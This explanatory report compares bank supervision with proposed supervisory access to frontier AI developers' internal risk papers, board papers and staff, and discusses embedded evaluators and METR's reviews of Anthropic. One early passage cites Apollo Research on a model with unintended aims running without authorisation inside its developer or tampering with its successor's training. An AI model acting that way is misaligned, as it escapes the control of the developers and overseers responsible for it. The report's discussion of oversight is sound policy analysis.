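# Supervisory access to AI developers' internal risk assessments, board papers and risk staff

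## What is supervisory access, and how does it differ from disclosure and audit?

Supervisory access is a public official's standing ability to read a company's internal records and question its staff, whether or not anyone suspects the company of breaking a rule. It is best known from banking, where officials routinely read board minutes and question risk officers. Some researchers have proposed it for the companies that train the most capable AI models. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, cited embedded bank supervisors as a precedent when he committed his company to hosting outside evaluators. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes the passage and attacks the comparison.

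Suppose a developer's engineers have used a new model to write code for six weeks, and no customer has it yet. The company's risk team tests the model and writes a memo warning senior management that the model may be dangerous and that its safeguards may not be enough. Arrangements differ in who outside the company can read that memo, and when. Under some, nobody can. Under others, the public reads an edited version months later, an official reads the memo only if they think to ask for it, or an outside evaluator who works in the company's building reads it the same afternoon.

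The public received a redacted version of Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026, while METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, read a private version along with extensive other non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Everyone else had only the redacted report and, from 5 November, METR's review.

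### The models, the papers and the people

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early policy paper, used the term for highly capable models whose abilities might endanger public safety. California and New York law use the amount of computation in training, which is easier to check, and set the threshold at 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is a company that trains such models.

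Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model for its own work, such as coding or research, whether or not it ever releases the model. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), some of the most severe risks of losing control of a model may arise at this stage, often long before release. A model with aims its developer did not intend might start running without authorisation inside the company, or tamper with the training of its successor. Outside testers who receive the finished model shortly before launch are too late to catch this. They also see only the model, and Apollo Research, which itself tests models, points out that many risks depend just as much on the procedures around it, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every use and how staff respond when a model behaves badly. Testers can learn about these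 procedures from the company's documents and staff, but not by questioning the model.

The most general of the documents is the safety framework, which sets out how a developer assesses severe risks and what it will do to limit them. METR, which compares these frameworks across companies, describes them as commitments. For a particular model, the developer's researchers and safety evaluators write an internal risk assessment, which gives the company's own judgement of what harm the model could do and whether the safeguards are sufficient. The risk team's memo is a short example of such an assessment.

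Board papers are the agendas, briefings, risk reports and minutes of the board of directors and its committees. Executives and their staff write the briefings, and a company secretary normally takes the minutes. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, expects an AI company's reports to its board to include heat maps (charts that rank risks by likelihood and severity), risk registers (running lists of known risks) and descriptions of particular models. An outsider can read the risk assessment to learn what the technical staff believed, and the board papers to learn how much of that reached the directors and what the directors decided.

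Supervisory access also covers risk staff, the people who assess and challenge risk inside the company. They include safety evaluators, internal auditors and the chief risk officer, or whoever does that job under another title. They write many of the company's risk documents and can explain what they left out and why.

### The three lines model

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) publishes a standard description of how companies divide the work of managing and checking risks, called the three lines model. The first line is the people who build and run the product and manage its risks as they go. Schuett suggests that at an AI company this means research leads and product managers, up to the executive in charge of technology or science. The second line is specialists who advise, monitor and challenge those people on risk. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the company's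 governance and risk controls work. The first two lines belong to management, while internal audit answers to the board, which hires and fires its head. Internal audit also has a right of access to any people, records and data it needs. The IIA's *Statements of Position* have included a revised version of the model since 8 July 2026. The revision keeps the core structure, according to *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026).

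*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) argues that AI companies need internal auditors because auditors who are independent of senior management can give directors less biased information. Who wrote a document therefore matters a good deal to an outside reader. The team that built a model, the specialists who challenged that team and the auditors who checked both may describe the same safeguard quite differently.

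Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the arrangement lowers risk. He cites a 2021 survey of 415 chief audit executives in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, in which 88% reported using the model, rising to 96% at financial institutions. As of 2022, he had found no public evidence that big technology companies or AI research labs had adopted it, though the big companies did seem to have internal audit functions. He also reports the criticism that risk specialists may not realise they see only what the builders choose to show them. An official who reads the specialists' reports has the same problem. Schuett mentions a 2015 proposal to add a fourth line to the model for financial institutions, made up of supervisory authorities and external auditors who work closely with internal audit.

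### Supervision and its neighbours

Supervision is continuing oversight by officials who can demand non-public information and have discretion over how to act on it. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, bases his definition on these two elements and traces both to bank oversight. Officials can review internal documents, sit in on meetings, interview employees at any level and ask for more when an answer does not satisfy them. Depending on what they find, they can choose to offer informal guidance, require a change of practice, delay a product or begin enforcement.

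Both elements matter in the case of the memo. A supervisor who has read it might ask the chief risk officer what the company has done since, even if the company has broken no rule. An official who had the same document but no discretion could only compare it with the rules in force, which may not cover the case. Discretion is also the contentious element. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the full article behind Wills's essay, concedes that supervisors have real power, sometimes with limited accountability. It would reserve supervision for problems that no other form of regulation can handle, and it counts frontier AI among them.

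With public disclosure, the company writes for everyone and decides what to include beyond what the law requires. Its reasons for withholding information need not be self-serving. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two: some safety information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. A memo on exactly how a model could do harm might be withheld for both reasons.

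Incident reporting rules require a company to notify an authority when a defined type of event happens. This can inform officials quickly, but a risk team that warns in writing that a model *may* be dangerous has not necessarily recorded an event. The duty to report might never arise, or might arise only after the harm the team feared.

An auditor can see as much as a supervisor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, and continuing evaluation against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. An auditor with that access could well read the memo, but would produce only a finding, which somebody else has to act on. Current practice also falls well short of the definition. According to the same paper, most third-party assessments rely on public information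 and publicly available products, and when an assessor does receive non-public information, the developer can substantially influence the timing, the scope and what the assessor publishes.

Investigators may have strong powers to compel evidence, but only once they suspect a breach. By the time they obtain an internal memo, it may serve mainly to establish what the company knew. Wills places supervisory access outside the normal investigatory process, because officials read such documents routinely and don't need to suspect a breach first, though what they read may lead them to suspect one.

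A regulator can use several of these methods at once. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a proposal for regulating frontier AI, says regulators will probably need both information-sharing requirements and investigative powers, and would also have independent third parties verify developers' key claims. It suggests, for example, requiring developers to submit a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, before deploying a new frontier system.

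### Five steps of access

Outsiders can have more or less access to a company's internal information. Five levels cover most of the range, and the company gradually loses control over what the outsider sees as the level rises.

1. A published report. The company chooses what to write and what to remove, subject to any contents the law prescribes. The memo might survive as one sentence, or not at all.
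2. A confidential summary written by the company. The recipient may set the questions, but the company still selects the facts and words the answers. It can be franker than in public, since competitors and attackers will not read the result.
3. A full document on request. The outsider chooses the document and reads what the staff wrote for one another. To ask for the memo, however, someone outside must know or guess that it exists.
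4. A standing right to documents and interviews. The outsider chooses, repeatedly, without negotiating each request. An official could call for every risk assessment of the past quarter and then question the authors. The company's remaining influence lies in what its staff put in writing, how it searches its files and how openly people talk.
5. Staff working inside the company. The outsiders choose what to look at from day to day, within the systems and meetings that their terms open to them, and they may come across things they would never have known to request.

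Anthropic has given METR access at more than one of these steps. For its updated review of the research-automation section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, METR had five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review of the report, and answers to more than two dozen questions. This access combined steps 2 and 3. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access, which is step 5. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes six people with company equipment and workspace.

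Embedded evaluators are members of an outside organisation who work within a developer with access close to that of an employee. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), this access lets them watch models develop during training, follow the decisions that govern those models and speak directly to staff. Anthropic adds that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

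The terms of embedded access vary. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four organisations in November 2026. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one organisation's part, which involved six people for four months with "scoped rules of access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the pilot appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he would grant. An embedded evaluator with a narrow remit may well see less than an outside official with a broad right to documents.

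Permission to read is also separate from permission to publish. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave the evaluators access to their most capable internal models and had a say in what METR could disclose. METR reported that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), however, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, on the ground that it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, and it kept the right to state that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Apollo Research secured a similar right from OpenAI to explain publicly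 the conditions and limits of its work.

Arrangements that give the same level of access can still differ in who can end them. METR works inside Anthropic with the company's consent, and SE Gyges objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has there, whereas a government regulator's authority over a bank does not depend on the bank's consent. An official with a statutory right to documents may see less of a developer's daily work than an embedded evaluator does, but the developer cannot withdraw that right because it dislikes the official's questions.

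## What can bank supervisors see, and under what powers?

Statutes give bank supervisors a right to documents and interviews, with few limits on subject. Three federal agencies supervise banks in the United States. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises banks with a national charter. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the country's central bank, supervises the holding companies that own banks and the state-chartered banks that have joined its system.

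Section 481 of title 12 of the US Code, as reproduced by govinfo, lets OCC examiners make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and question its officers and agents under oath. The Federal Reserve's copy of the section includes a parallel power over a national bank's affiliates, whose officers, agents, directors and employees can all be questioned under oath. FDIC examiners have a similar power over insured banks under section 10 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act. The same section requires a full on-site examination of every insured bank at least once every 12 months, or every 18 months for some smaller banks in good condition. Congress did not list the documents that examiners may read. Loan files, risk committee briefings and auditors' working notes are all part of the bank's affairs, so examiners need not show that a document belongs to a particular category.

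For holding companies, the main provision is section 5 of the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956, which authorises the Fed to collect information across the whole group and to issue regulations and orders. According to *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017), how supervisors use this authority depends on accepted practice as well as law. Much of the contact between a bank and its supervisors, such as standing meetings, follows customs that have developed around a power to compel.

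Section 8 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act backs all this with penalties. If a bank engages in an "unsafe or unsound practice", the agencies can order it to stop, issue a temporary order while the case proceeds, or fine it, and the FDIC can end its deposit insurance. Congress never defined the phrase. The OCC (2026) notes in the preamble to a new rule that some courts have used a description John Horne, then chairman of the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, gave Congress in 1966. He described it as conduct contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation that could lead to abnormal risk or loss. That loose standard left much to the examiner's judgement.

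The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises more than 100 of the largest banks in the euro area and associated countries, under Council Regulation 1024/2013. Article 10 allows the ECB to require any information it needs for its tasks, including at regular intervals. Under Article 11, its staff can demand documents, copy books and records, and obtain written or oral explanations from a bank's managers and employees. They can also interview outsiders who consent. Article 12 allows inspections of business premises, without notice when an effective inspection requires it, and Article 13 covers countries where a court must first authorise the inspection.

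In the United Kingdom, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the safety of banks, and the Financial Conduct Authority supervises how they treat customers and behave in markets. Both rely on the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. Section 165 lets them demand information or documents by written notice, and section 167 provides for formal investigations. Section 166, which is more unusual, lets either regulator require a report on a matter it chooses from a "skilled person", typically an accounting, law or consulting firm. The regulator can appoint the firm itself or approve the bank's choice, and the bank pays either way. This allows a small supervisory team to use outside specialists on a hard question, such as whether a bank's trading model works.

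PRA rules also require banks to deal with it openly and to disclose anything it would reasonably expect to be told about. This helps a supervisor who does not know what to ask for, because the bank must raise the matter itself.

Britain long managed without most of these powers. The Bank of England relied on persuasion and personal relationships until 1979, Woods (2026) recalls in *Clinical supervision*, a speech he gave as head of the PRA. In the 1920s its Governor, Montagu Norman, believed that overseas businesses bought by Barclays and Lloyds put both banks at risk, but he could not make the banks sell. He instead denied the businesses access to the Bank's facilities, which had little immediate effect. Parliament gave the Bank a formal role only after a series of failures in the 1970s, when allegedly as few as six people worked directly on supervision.

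Woods concedes that the modern arrangement seems "extraordinarily broad and intrusive" for a capitalist economy. He explains it partly by the cost of financial crises, which research he cites puts at around 43% of GDP on average. He also gives a reason specific to banks. The deposits that people use as money are debts of the bank, so the public has an interest in the health of the whole company, whereas a food inspector can test the food and ignore the firm's strategy. The damage a failure can do is an argument for close oversight in any dangerous industry, but the point about deposits is harder to apply outside banking.

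### A supervisory year

Eisenbach and five colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York described in detail how supervisors use these powers. They talked to supervisory staff, read internal guidance and analysed records of hours worked and findings issued, up to the end of 2014. They did not assess whether the supervision succeeded. The hours are approximate because staff reported their own.

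The New York Fed had about 675 supervisory staff at the end of 2014. By February 2016 it was responsible for 12 of the 16 firms the Fed regarded as the largest and most complex, and each had its own team. In 2014 each team had the equivalent of 8 to 21 full-time staff, with an average of 12. Specialists in credit, liquidity, market and other risks added 2 to 18 more per firm, with an average of 9. A typical firm therefore had about 20 supervisors from the New York Fed alone, and other agencies supervised its subsidiaries. Across the whole Federal Reserve, Lucca and Townsend counted about 4,500 supervisory employees in 2015, roughly 50% more than before the financial crisis.

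The teams were organized to match the firms they supervised. A senior supervisory officer dealt with the chief executive and the board. Financial analysts met the chief finance officer, business line specialists met the heads of the main businesses, and others dealt with the chief operating officer. Risk specialists met internal auditors and the staff who reported to the chief risk officer. The Fed limited each person to about five years with one firm, but senior officers moved on after 2.3 years on average. This turnover protected their independence, but the team lost some of its knowledge of the bank.

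The team began each year by making its own assessment of the main risks at the firm. The senior officer used this to draw up a supervision plan, which the firm did not see. A central committee of Fed officials set the final priorities and reviewed the plan with the team twice a year.

The supervisory teams could request any report or data the firm produced. They received many internal reports without asking, some daily, and had access to the firm's own reporting systems. They were particularly interested in reports for business heads, senior managers and directors, because these showed what the decision makers had known. In meetings they asked questions such as "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" They often put the same question to several people, since inconsistent answers can point to a problem.

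Eisenbach and colleagues report that the volume of documents made a comprehensive review difficult, so the teams read regular reports mainly for changes. Teams reading this way could easily miss a danger that had been in the reports for years without being flagged.

**Using the bank's own checks.** Twenty people cannot inspect every transaction at a global bank. Under the Fed's strategy, the bank remains responsible for finding and managing its risks, and supervisors assess whether its processes for doing so are strong. Woods calls this approach "meta-regulation". Under it, the chief risk officer's staff and internal auditors are especially valuable to supervisors because they have already done much of the checking.

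The US banking agencies wrote in a 2003 joint policy statement that examiners should have full and timely access to internal audit's staff, working papers, plans and reports. An audit report gives only a conclusion, but an examiner can learn from the working papers what the auditors tested, what they left out and whether anyone softened a finding before it reached the board.

**Targeted examinations.** When something in the routine flow of information worried the supervisory team, it could look more closely, either informally or through an examination. Teams often preferred the informal route because it was quicker. For a targeted examination, the team first sent the bank a letter requesting information, then wrote a memo setting out the questions and procedures. Examiners tested transactions, held meetings and recorded their conclusions, which more senior staff reviewed. The examiners then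 presented the results to the bank in person and followed up with a written report.

Some examinations were "horizontal", meaning that supervisors asked several banks the same questions at once. The annual review of large banks' capital planning, which covered 33 firms in 2016, worked similarly. Such comparisons can reveal that one bank's controls are far weaker than its competitors', which nobody inside the bank can know.

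Formal examinations took up a minor share of staff time in the study's breakdown. Of the equivalent of 189 people working on the largest firms in 2014, 113 did routine monitoring or other activities, 30 worked on horizontal programmes, 25 on examinations of single firms and 21 on the informal closer reviews. Elsewhere Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that about half of the teams' work involved more than one firm, so some of the routine monitoring presumably helped them compare firms too.

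A supervisor who found a weakness usually wrote to the board or one of its executive-level committees. In the mildest formal finding, a "matter requiring attention", the supervisor named the problem and gave the bank a reasonable period to fix it. A "matter requiring immediate attention" was more urgent. Agreements between the Fed and the firm were more severe than either, and public orders and fines were more severe still.

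| Supervisory action | Who decides | Usually public? | Number, January 2011 to November 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matter requiring attention | The Fed alone | No | About 1,340 |
| Matter requiring immediate attention | The Fed alone | No | About 160 |
| Memorandum of understanding, or agreement under section 4(m) of the Bank Holding Company Act | The Fed and the firm agree terms | No | About 20 |
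| Written agreement, cease-and-desist order or other formal action | The firm consents, or the Fed imposes it | Yes | About 20 |

These counts cover the largest firms under the New York Fed. The public could normally learn of only about 20 of the more than 1,500 corrective actions.

**Remedies and escalation.** The bank wrote a plan to fix each problem, and the team tracked it. Before closing a finding, supervisors drew on their own tests and internal audit's work, and considered whether the fix would last. The process was slow. Of the matters requiring attention issued in those four years, about 680 had closed by November 2014, after an average of 1.4 years, and another 660 were still open, at an average age of 1.7 years. Supervisors could take more severe action if a bank did too little, or from the outset. A firm that breached a formal order risked fines, limits on its growth or an instruction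 to sell assets.

Once a year the team used what it had learned to give the bank a rating from 1 (strongest) to 5 (weakest) that covered risk management, financial condition and other components. The central committee reviewed the proposed ratings of all the largest firms together to keep them consistent. A poor rating could block mergers and new branches, so a bank had a commercial reason to satisfy its supervisors before they issued any order. In 2018 the Fed adopted a separate system for large holding companies, which rates capital, liquidity, and governance and controls.

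### Resident examiners and visiting teams

In the ten years before 2014, the New York Fed's supervisory teams spent roughly 90% of their hours in offices inside the banks. By 2014 the share had fallen to about 55%, and the New York Fed was moving the teams permanently into its own building. Supervisors could by then access the banks' internal systems remotely, so they no longer needed to be at a bank to read its reports. The New York Fed also wanted its staff to share information with colleagues who supervised other banks, and to think more independently.

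The OCC has traditionally stationed resident examiners at the largest national banks, while UK supervisors generally work from their own offices and visit. The European Central Bank combines the two approaches, with a standing team that follows each bank from outside and a separate inspection team that goes in for a defined task. Resident examiners can see people at short notice and learn things that never appear in a report. They may also come to see matters as the bank does, a risk that Woods considers unusually high whenever supervision is so close and continuous.

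The New York Fed's decision to move its supervisors out of banks' buildings shows that it thought they could work without desks there, as long as it kept its right to documents, systems and interviews. Eisenbach and colleagues do not measure whether supervisors learned more or less after the move.

### Why banks hand over candid papers

A frank memo could hurt a bank if a competitor, a journalist or a plaintiff's lawyer obtained it, and much of US banking law on information addresses this concern.

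Confidential supervisory information is the material that a regulator obtains or produces in supervision. Under part 261 of title 12 of the Code of Federal Regulations, nobody may disclose the Fed's confidential supervisory information without its permission. This rule also binds the bank, which may not show investors a good rating. The Freedom of Information Act exempts examination reports and related papers from public requests. OpenJurist's *18 USC 1906* reproduces a criminal provision against examiners who reveal the names of a bank's borrowers or the collateral for their loans. But a memo that the bank wrote for its own purposes does not become confidential merely because the Fed has a copy, and a litigant can still ask the bank for the original. The Comptroller may also publish the examination report of a national bank that fails to act on recommendations, after 90 days' notice.

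In court, the bank examination privilege also protects supervisors' opinions and recommendations, but not purely factual information. The privilege belongs to the regulator, and a judge can set it aside for good cause. K&L Gates lists it among the protections available to financial institutions but not to other companies. It is meant to let banks and examiners speak frankly without writing every letter with a future lawsuit in mind.

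Legal advice is a harder problem because a company that shows its lawyer's memo to one outsider normally loses the right to withhold it from others. K&L Gates notes that most courts apply this rule even when the outsider is a government agency. Congress made an exception for banks in section 1828(x) of title 12, which lets a bank give privileged material to a federal banking agency in the course of supervision and still withhold it from everyone else. Section 1821(t) provides similar protection when the agencies share the material among themselves. Lathrop GPM's *Commercial Financial Services Brief* explains that without such rules, banks would have to choose between making mandatory disclosures and keeping the privilege. Under the rule most courts apply, an AI developer would have to choose between showing an official its lawyers' advice on a dangerous model and keeping that advice privileged.

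Lawyers disagree about whether supervisors can demand privileged material. An article on JD Supra says bank regulators can interview in-house counsel in full and examine all their records. *Banking Regulators' Examination Authority Does Not Override Attorney-Client Privilege* disagrees, arguing that the privilege serves the public by encouraging clients to be open with their lawyers. Section 1828(x) does not resolve the dispute, because it deals with what happens after a bank has handed the material over. British law is clearer, since section 413 of the Financial Services and Markets Act provides that nobody has to produce legally privileged documents.

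Anyone who corruptly obstructs the examination of a financial institution faces up to five years in prison under section 1517 of title 18. The general offence of lying to a federal agency, in section 1001, carries the same maximum in most cases. A person who makes a false entry in a bank's books to deceive its regulators can receive up to 30 years under section 1005. These laws deter lies and forgery better than they deter withholding information, because an employee who decides not to write something down, or who answers only the question asked, seldom commits a crime. To discourage that, supervisors rely on their long relationship with the bank, which can expect more examinations if they catch it hiding something.

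### What US regulators changed in 2025 and 2026

American supervisors have recently narrowed what they look for and what they can require a bank to fix. On 29 October 2025 the Fed sent its examiners new operating principles, which it published in November. Examiners were to concentrate on material financial risks and not be distracted by procedures and documentation (Fortune, 2025). Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said this would "sharpen" the Fed's work. Another governor, Michael Barr, cautioned against narrowing oversight (Orrick, 2025).

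*Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, April 2026) contains the current instructions to examiners. They can issue a matter requiring attention on safety grounds only if a weakness has done significant harm to the bank's financial condition, or creates "a significant probability of significant harm" if the bank does not correct it. For an enforcement action over an unsafe practice, both the probability and the harm must be "abnormal", meaning substantially higher than significant. Examiners can raise lesser weaknesses as observations, which do not bind the bank.

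Several instructions reverse the practice that Eisenbach and colleagues described. In 2014 supervisors tested for themselves whether a bank had fixed a problem and asked whether the fix would last. Guynn and Williams tell them to rely on internal audit's confirmation when the audit function is satisfactory, and not to test whether the fix will last. If it fails later, examiners can issue a new finding. Horizontal reviews of the largest banks stop unless a senior official decides that the benefits of a particular review outweigh its costs. Examiners must also rely on the work of a subsidiary bank's main supervisor wherever reasonably possible.

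Under one change, if a bank finds a serious weakness itself and promptly starts a reasonable repair, examiners will by default treat the weakness as an observation rather than a formal finding. This may encourage candour, because a risk officer has less to fear from telling the supervisor about a weakness before examiners find it.

The OCC and the FDIC put similar limits into a binding rule that took effect on 2 November 2026, summarised in the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026). A practice now counts as unsafe or unsound only if it has already materially harmed the bank, or is likely to cause material financial harm to the bank or a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. Damage to reputation alone does not count. The threshold for a matter requiring attention is somewhat lower. Examiners can issue one if they reasonably expect such financial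 harm or risk of loss under current or foreseeable conditions, or if the bank has actually breached banking law. Management need not take an observation to the board. Jones Day's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency and Consistency for Supervisory and Enforcement* (2026) adds that the OCC published its internal manual on these findings for the first time. The Fed did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026).

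The agencies received 36 comments on their proposal. Supporters complained that a high share of findings concerned non-financial matters, and that examiners had been making policy in private, bank by bank, instead of proposing public rules. Opponents replied that poor policies and procedures can be early signs of financial trouble, and that examiners would now have to wait too long to act. The agencies answered that opponents had not demonstrated this link and that it did not match the agencies' supervisory experience. After a review of all the Fed's outstanding findings, Bowman (2026) testified to Congress that many cited procedural or documentation deficiencies rather than threats to safety. She also described a proposal to replace subjective assessments of management in the bank rating system with measurable factors.

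An OCC examiner still has the power to read any paper in the bank and question its officers under oath. But an examiner who reads a warning about a weak control, at a bank that has lost no money, is now more likely to let management decide what to do about it. This change matters for any plan to copy bank supervision for AI, because an internal AI risk assessment consists mostly of judgements about controls and about harm that has not happened yet.

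The Fed is also changing how it staffs and organises supervision. Bloomberg's *Fed Says Bank Supervisors Should Focus on Material Risk in Exams* (2025) mentions a plan to cut the staff of the Fed's supervision and regulation division by roughly 30%. In October 2026, the Fed was reorganising supervision into five regions, each under a single leader, and planned to raise the size at which a bank comes under tougher standards, according to Berry's *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (2026).

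## How well has that access worked in banking?

Bank supervisors have missed or mishandled dangers at several large banks whose papers they could read at will, but statistical studies suggest that closer supervision makes banks safer on average. When access fails to prevent a disaster, the bank may have hidden the danger from supervisors, or supervisors may have read about it and underestimated it, or they may have understood it and done too little. Stronger powers to demand information help only when the bank has hidden something.

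Outsiders can seldom tell which of these happened, because supervisory papers are confidential. The main exception comes after a bank fails. Since 1991, US law has required an agency's inspector general to investigate when a failed bank costs the deposit insurance fund a material sum, currently more than $50 million. Most of these reports concern small banks, since governments have usually kept larger ones afloat. Daniel Tarullo, a Harvard law professor, led the Federal Reserve's work on regulation as a governor after the financial crisis. In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026), he calls the reviews of three failures in 2023 essentially the first look into the supervision of larger banks.

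### JPMorgan and the "London Whale"

In early 2012, traders in JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, built up enormous positions in credit derivatives, contracts that pay out according to whether companies repay their debts. Rivals called one of them the London Whale because his trades moved the market. The bank lost at least $6.2 billion. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reconstructed the episode in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), using the bank's emails and recorded calls and the OCC's records.

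The portfolio tripled in three months, to a face value of $157 billion. According to the subcommittee, JPMorgan did not tell the OCC about this growth. It left the portfolio's figures out of routine reports and answered examiners' questions with general assurances and totals too broad to be useful. In January 2012 the bank had told examiners it expected the portfolio to shrink. The OCC had a resident team at the bank and a legal right to examine all its affairs, but examiners who believed a portfolio was small and shrinking had little reason to ask for its daily records.

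The OCC did receive reports showing that the bank had broken its own risk limits hundreds of times, according to Mother Jones' *I Can't Keep This Going*, an account of the Senate hearing. OCC officials testified that they had been concentrating on parts of the bank they considered riskier. The bank had also adopted a new risk model, which roughly halved the office's measured risk overnight. When Senator Carl Levin asked whether the new measure should have been a red flag, an OCC official said yes. The subcommittee criticised the OCC for failing to investigate the breaches or notice that data had disappeared from the routine reports.

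JPMorgan's managers also pressed traders to change how they calculated losses in order to understate them by some $660 million over several months. An examiner with every internal report from those months would still have seen the understated losses. To find the error, the OCC would have had to test the valuations itself or question the traders who produced them.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology start-ups, failed on 10 March 2023. Its main weakness was visible from outside. It had put much of its depositors' money into long-dated government and mortgage bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose in 2022, and bank analysts knew about the losses. About 94% of its deposits were above the insurance limit, compared with about 45% across the industry, so most of the money belonged to customers with a strong reason to withdraw it. On 8 March the bank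 announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after.

Supervisors at the Fed had all this information, and could also see that the bank had quadrupled in size within a few years, had given up its protection against rising rates, and had gone without a chief risk officer for most of its last year. Tarullo read the supervisory letters that the Fed later released and found no sign that its staff had grasped how badly rising rates could hurt the bank. The Fed's inspector general concluded that the bonds' high credit quality had apparently reassured supervisors. A government bond will almost certainly be repaid, but a bank that has to sell it early may still take a large loss. Tarullo also thinks supervisors looked almost exclusively at how the bank managed its liquidity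 risk, the risk of being unable to meet withdrawals, and neglected how much of that risk it had.

Supervisors found serious problems at Silicon Valley Bank but acted too slowly. According to the Federal Reserve's own April 2023 review, led by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision, they issued six findings on liquidity in November 2021, two of them requiring immediate attention. In May 2022 they issued three more on the board's oversight, risk management and internal audit. In August 2022 they lowered the bank's governance rating and began preparing a memorandum of understanding that would have committed the bank to fixing the problems. In November they issued a finding on its interest rate modelling. When the bank failed, 16 months after the first liquidity findings, the memorandum was still unfinished and 31 findings were open, about three times the average for similar banks.

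This pace was fairly typical. The findings that Eisenbach and colleagues tracked took well over a year to resolve on average. A process this slow may work for a bank with poor records, but SVB failed two days after it announced its bond losses.

Some of the delay came from the Fed's own procedures. Staff told Barr's reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion. Tarullo cannot tell from the published record how much of the delay was due to patient examiners and how much to demanding superiors. In one case, the bank's models produced unfavourable results on liquidity and interest rates, and management responded by changing the models' assumptions. Tarullo writes that "a redder flag for supervisors is hard to imagine" and says the examiners themselves should have acted.

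Two other banks failed that spring. The FDIC later blamed its own weak oversight of Signature Bank partly on unfilled posts and a lack of relevant experience in the team. First Republic might have survived if the two earlier failures had not frightened its depositors, so its collapse is weaker evidence of a mistake in supervising it.

### Credit Suisse

Frequent inspections and many demands from a supervisor may not be enough to make a bank change. The Swiss Financial Market Supervisory Authority (FINMA) had used both at Credit Suisse for years before the state arranged the bank's emergency sale to UBS on 19 March 2023.

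FINMA carried out 108 on-site reviews at Credit Suisse between 2018 and 2022, according to its report *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023). It recorded 382 points on which the bank had to act and classed 113 of them as high or critical risk. Since 2012 it had also opened 11 enforcement proceedings against the bank. Credit Suisse nevertheless had repeated scandals, and it lost billions of dollars in 2021 when a single client, the investment firm Archegos, collapsed. Customers withdrew huge sums in October 2022 and again in March 2023.

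FINMA argued that it had used its powers fully but that they were too weak. Unlike its British and American counterparts, it could not fine banks. It asked for that power and for a regime that would hold named senior managers responsible for their areas. In December 2024, a Swiss parliamentary inquiry put the main blame on Credit Suisse's directors and executives but also faulted FINMA. In 2017 FINMA had granted the bank relief from capital rules, and that relief made the parent bank look stronger than it was.

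Many inspections were therefore not enough, at least without the power or will to penalize managers who ignored them. The 382 demands are also ambiguous evidence of vigilance, because each new demand could mean that FINMA was alert or that earlier ones had not worked.

### Statistical evidence

Case studies of failed banks leave out the banks that supervisors saved. To estimate the general effect of supervision, researchers need to compare banks that received more of it with similar banks that received less. Supervisors spend more time on banks that worry them, so a simple comparison would link more supervision with more risk, even if the supervision was reducing that risk.

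Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, economists then at the New York Fed, avoided this problem in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020). The Federal Reserve divides the country into 12 districts, each with its own supervisory staff, and each district gives extra attention to its largest banks. A medium-sized bank might therefore rank near the top in a district with few large banks and much lower in another. The economists used records of supervisors' hours to confirm that top-ranked banks received more attention, even after adjusting for size, complexity and risk. They then matched these banks with similar ones that ranked lower in other districts.

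The top-ranked banks held safer loans, had steadier results and suffered less in industry downturns. Their growth and profits were no lower, which matters because banks often complain that close supervision stops them from lending.

The comparison shows little about the very largest banks, because they have no equivalents in other districts. A locally prominent bank may also behave cautiously for reasons unrelated to its supervisors. An hour of supervision can be spent reading board papers, testing loans or arguing with an executive, so the results cannot show how much of the benefit came from access to internal papers.

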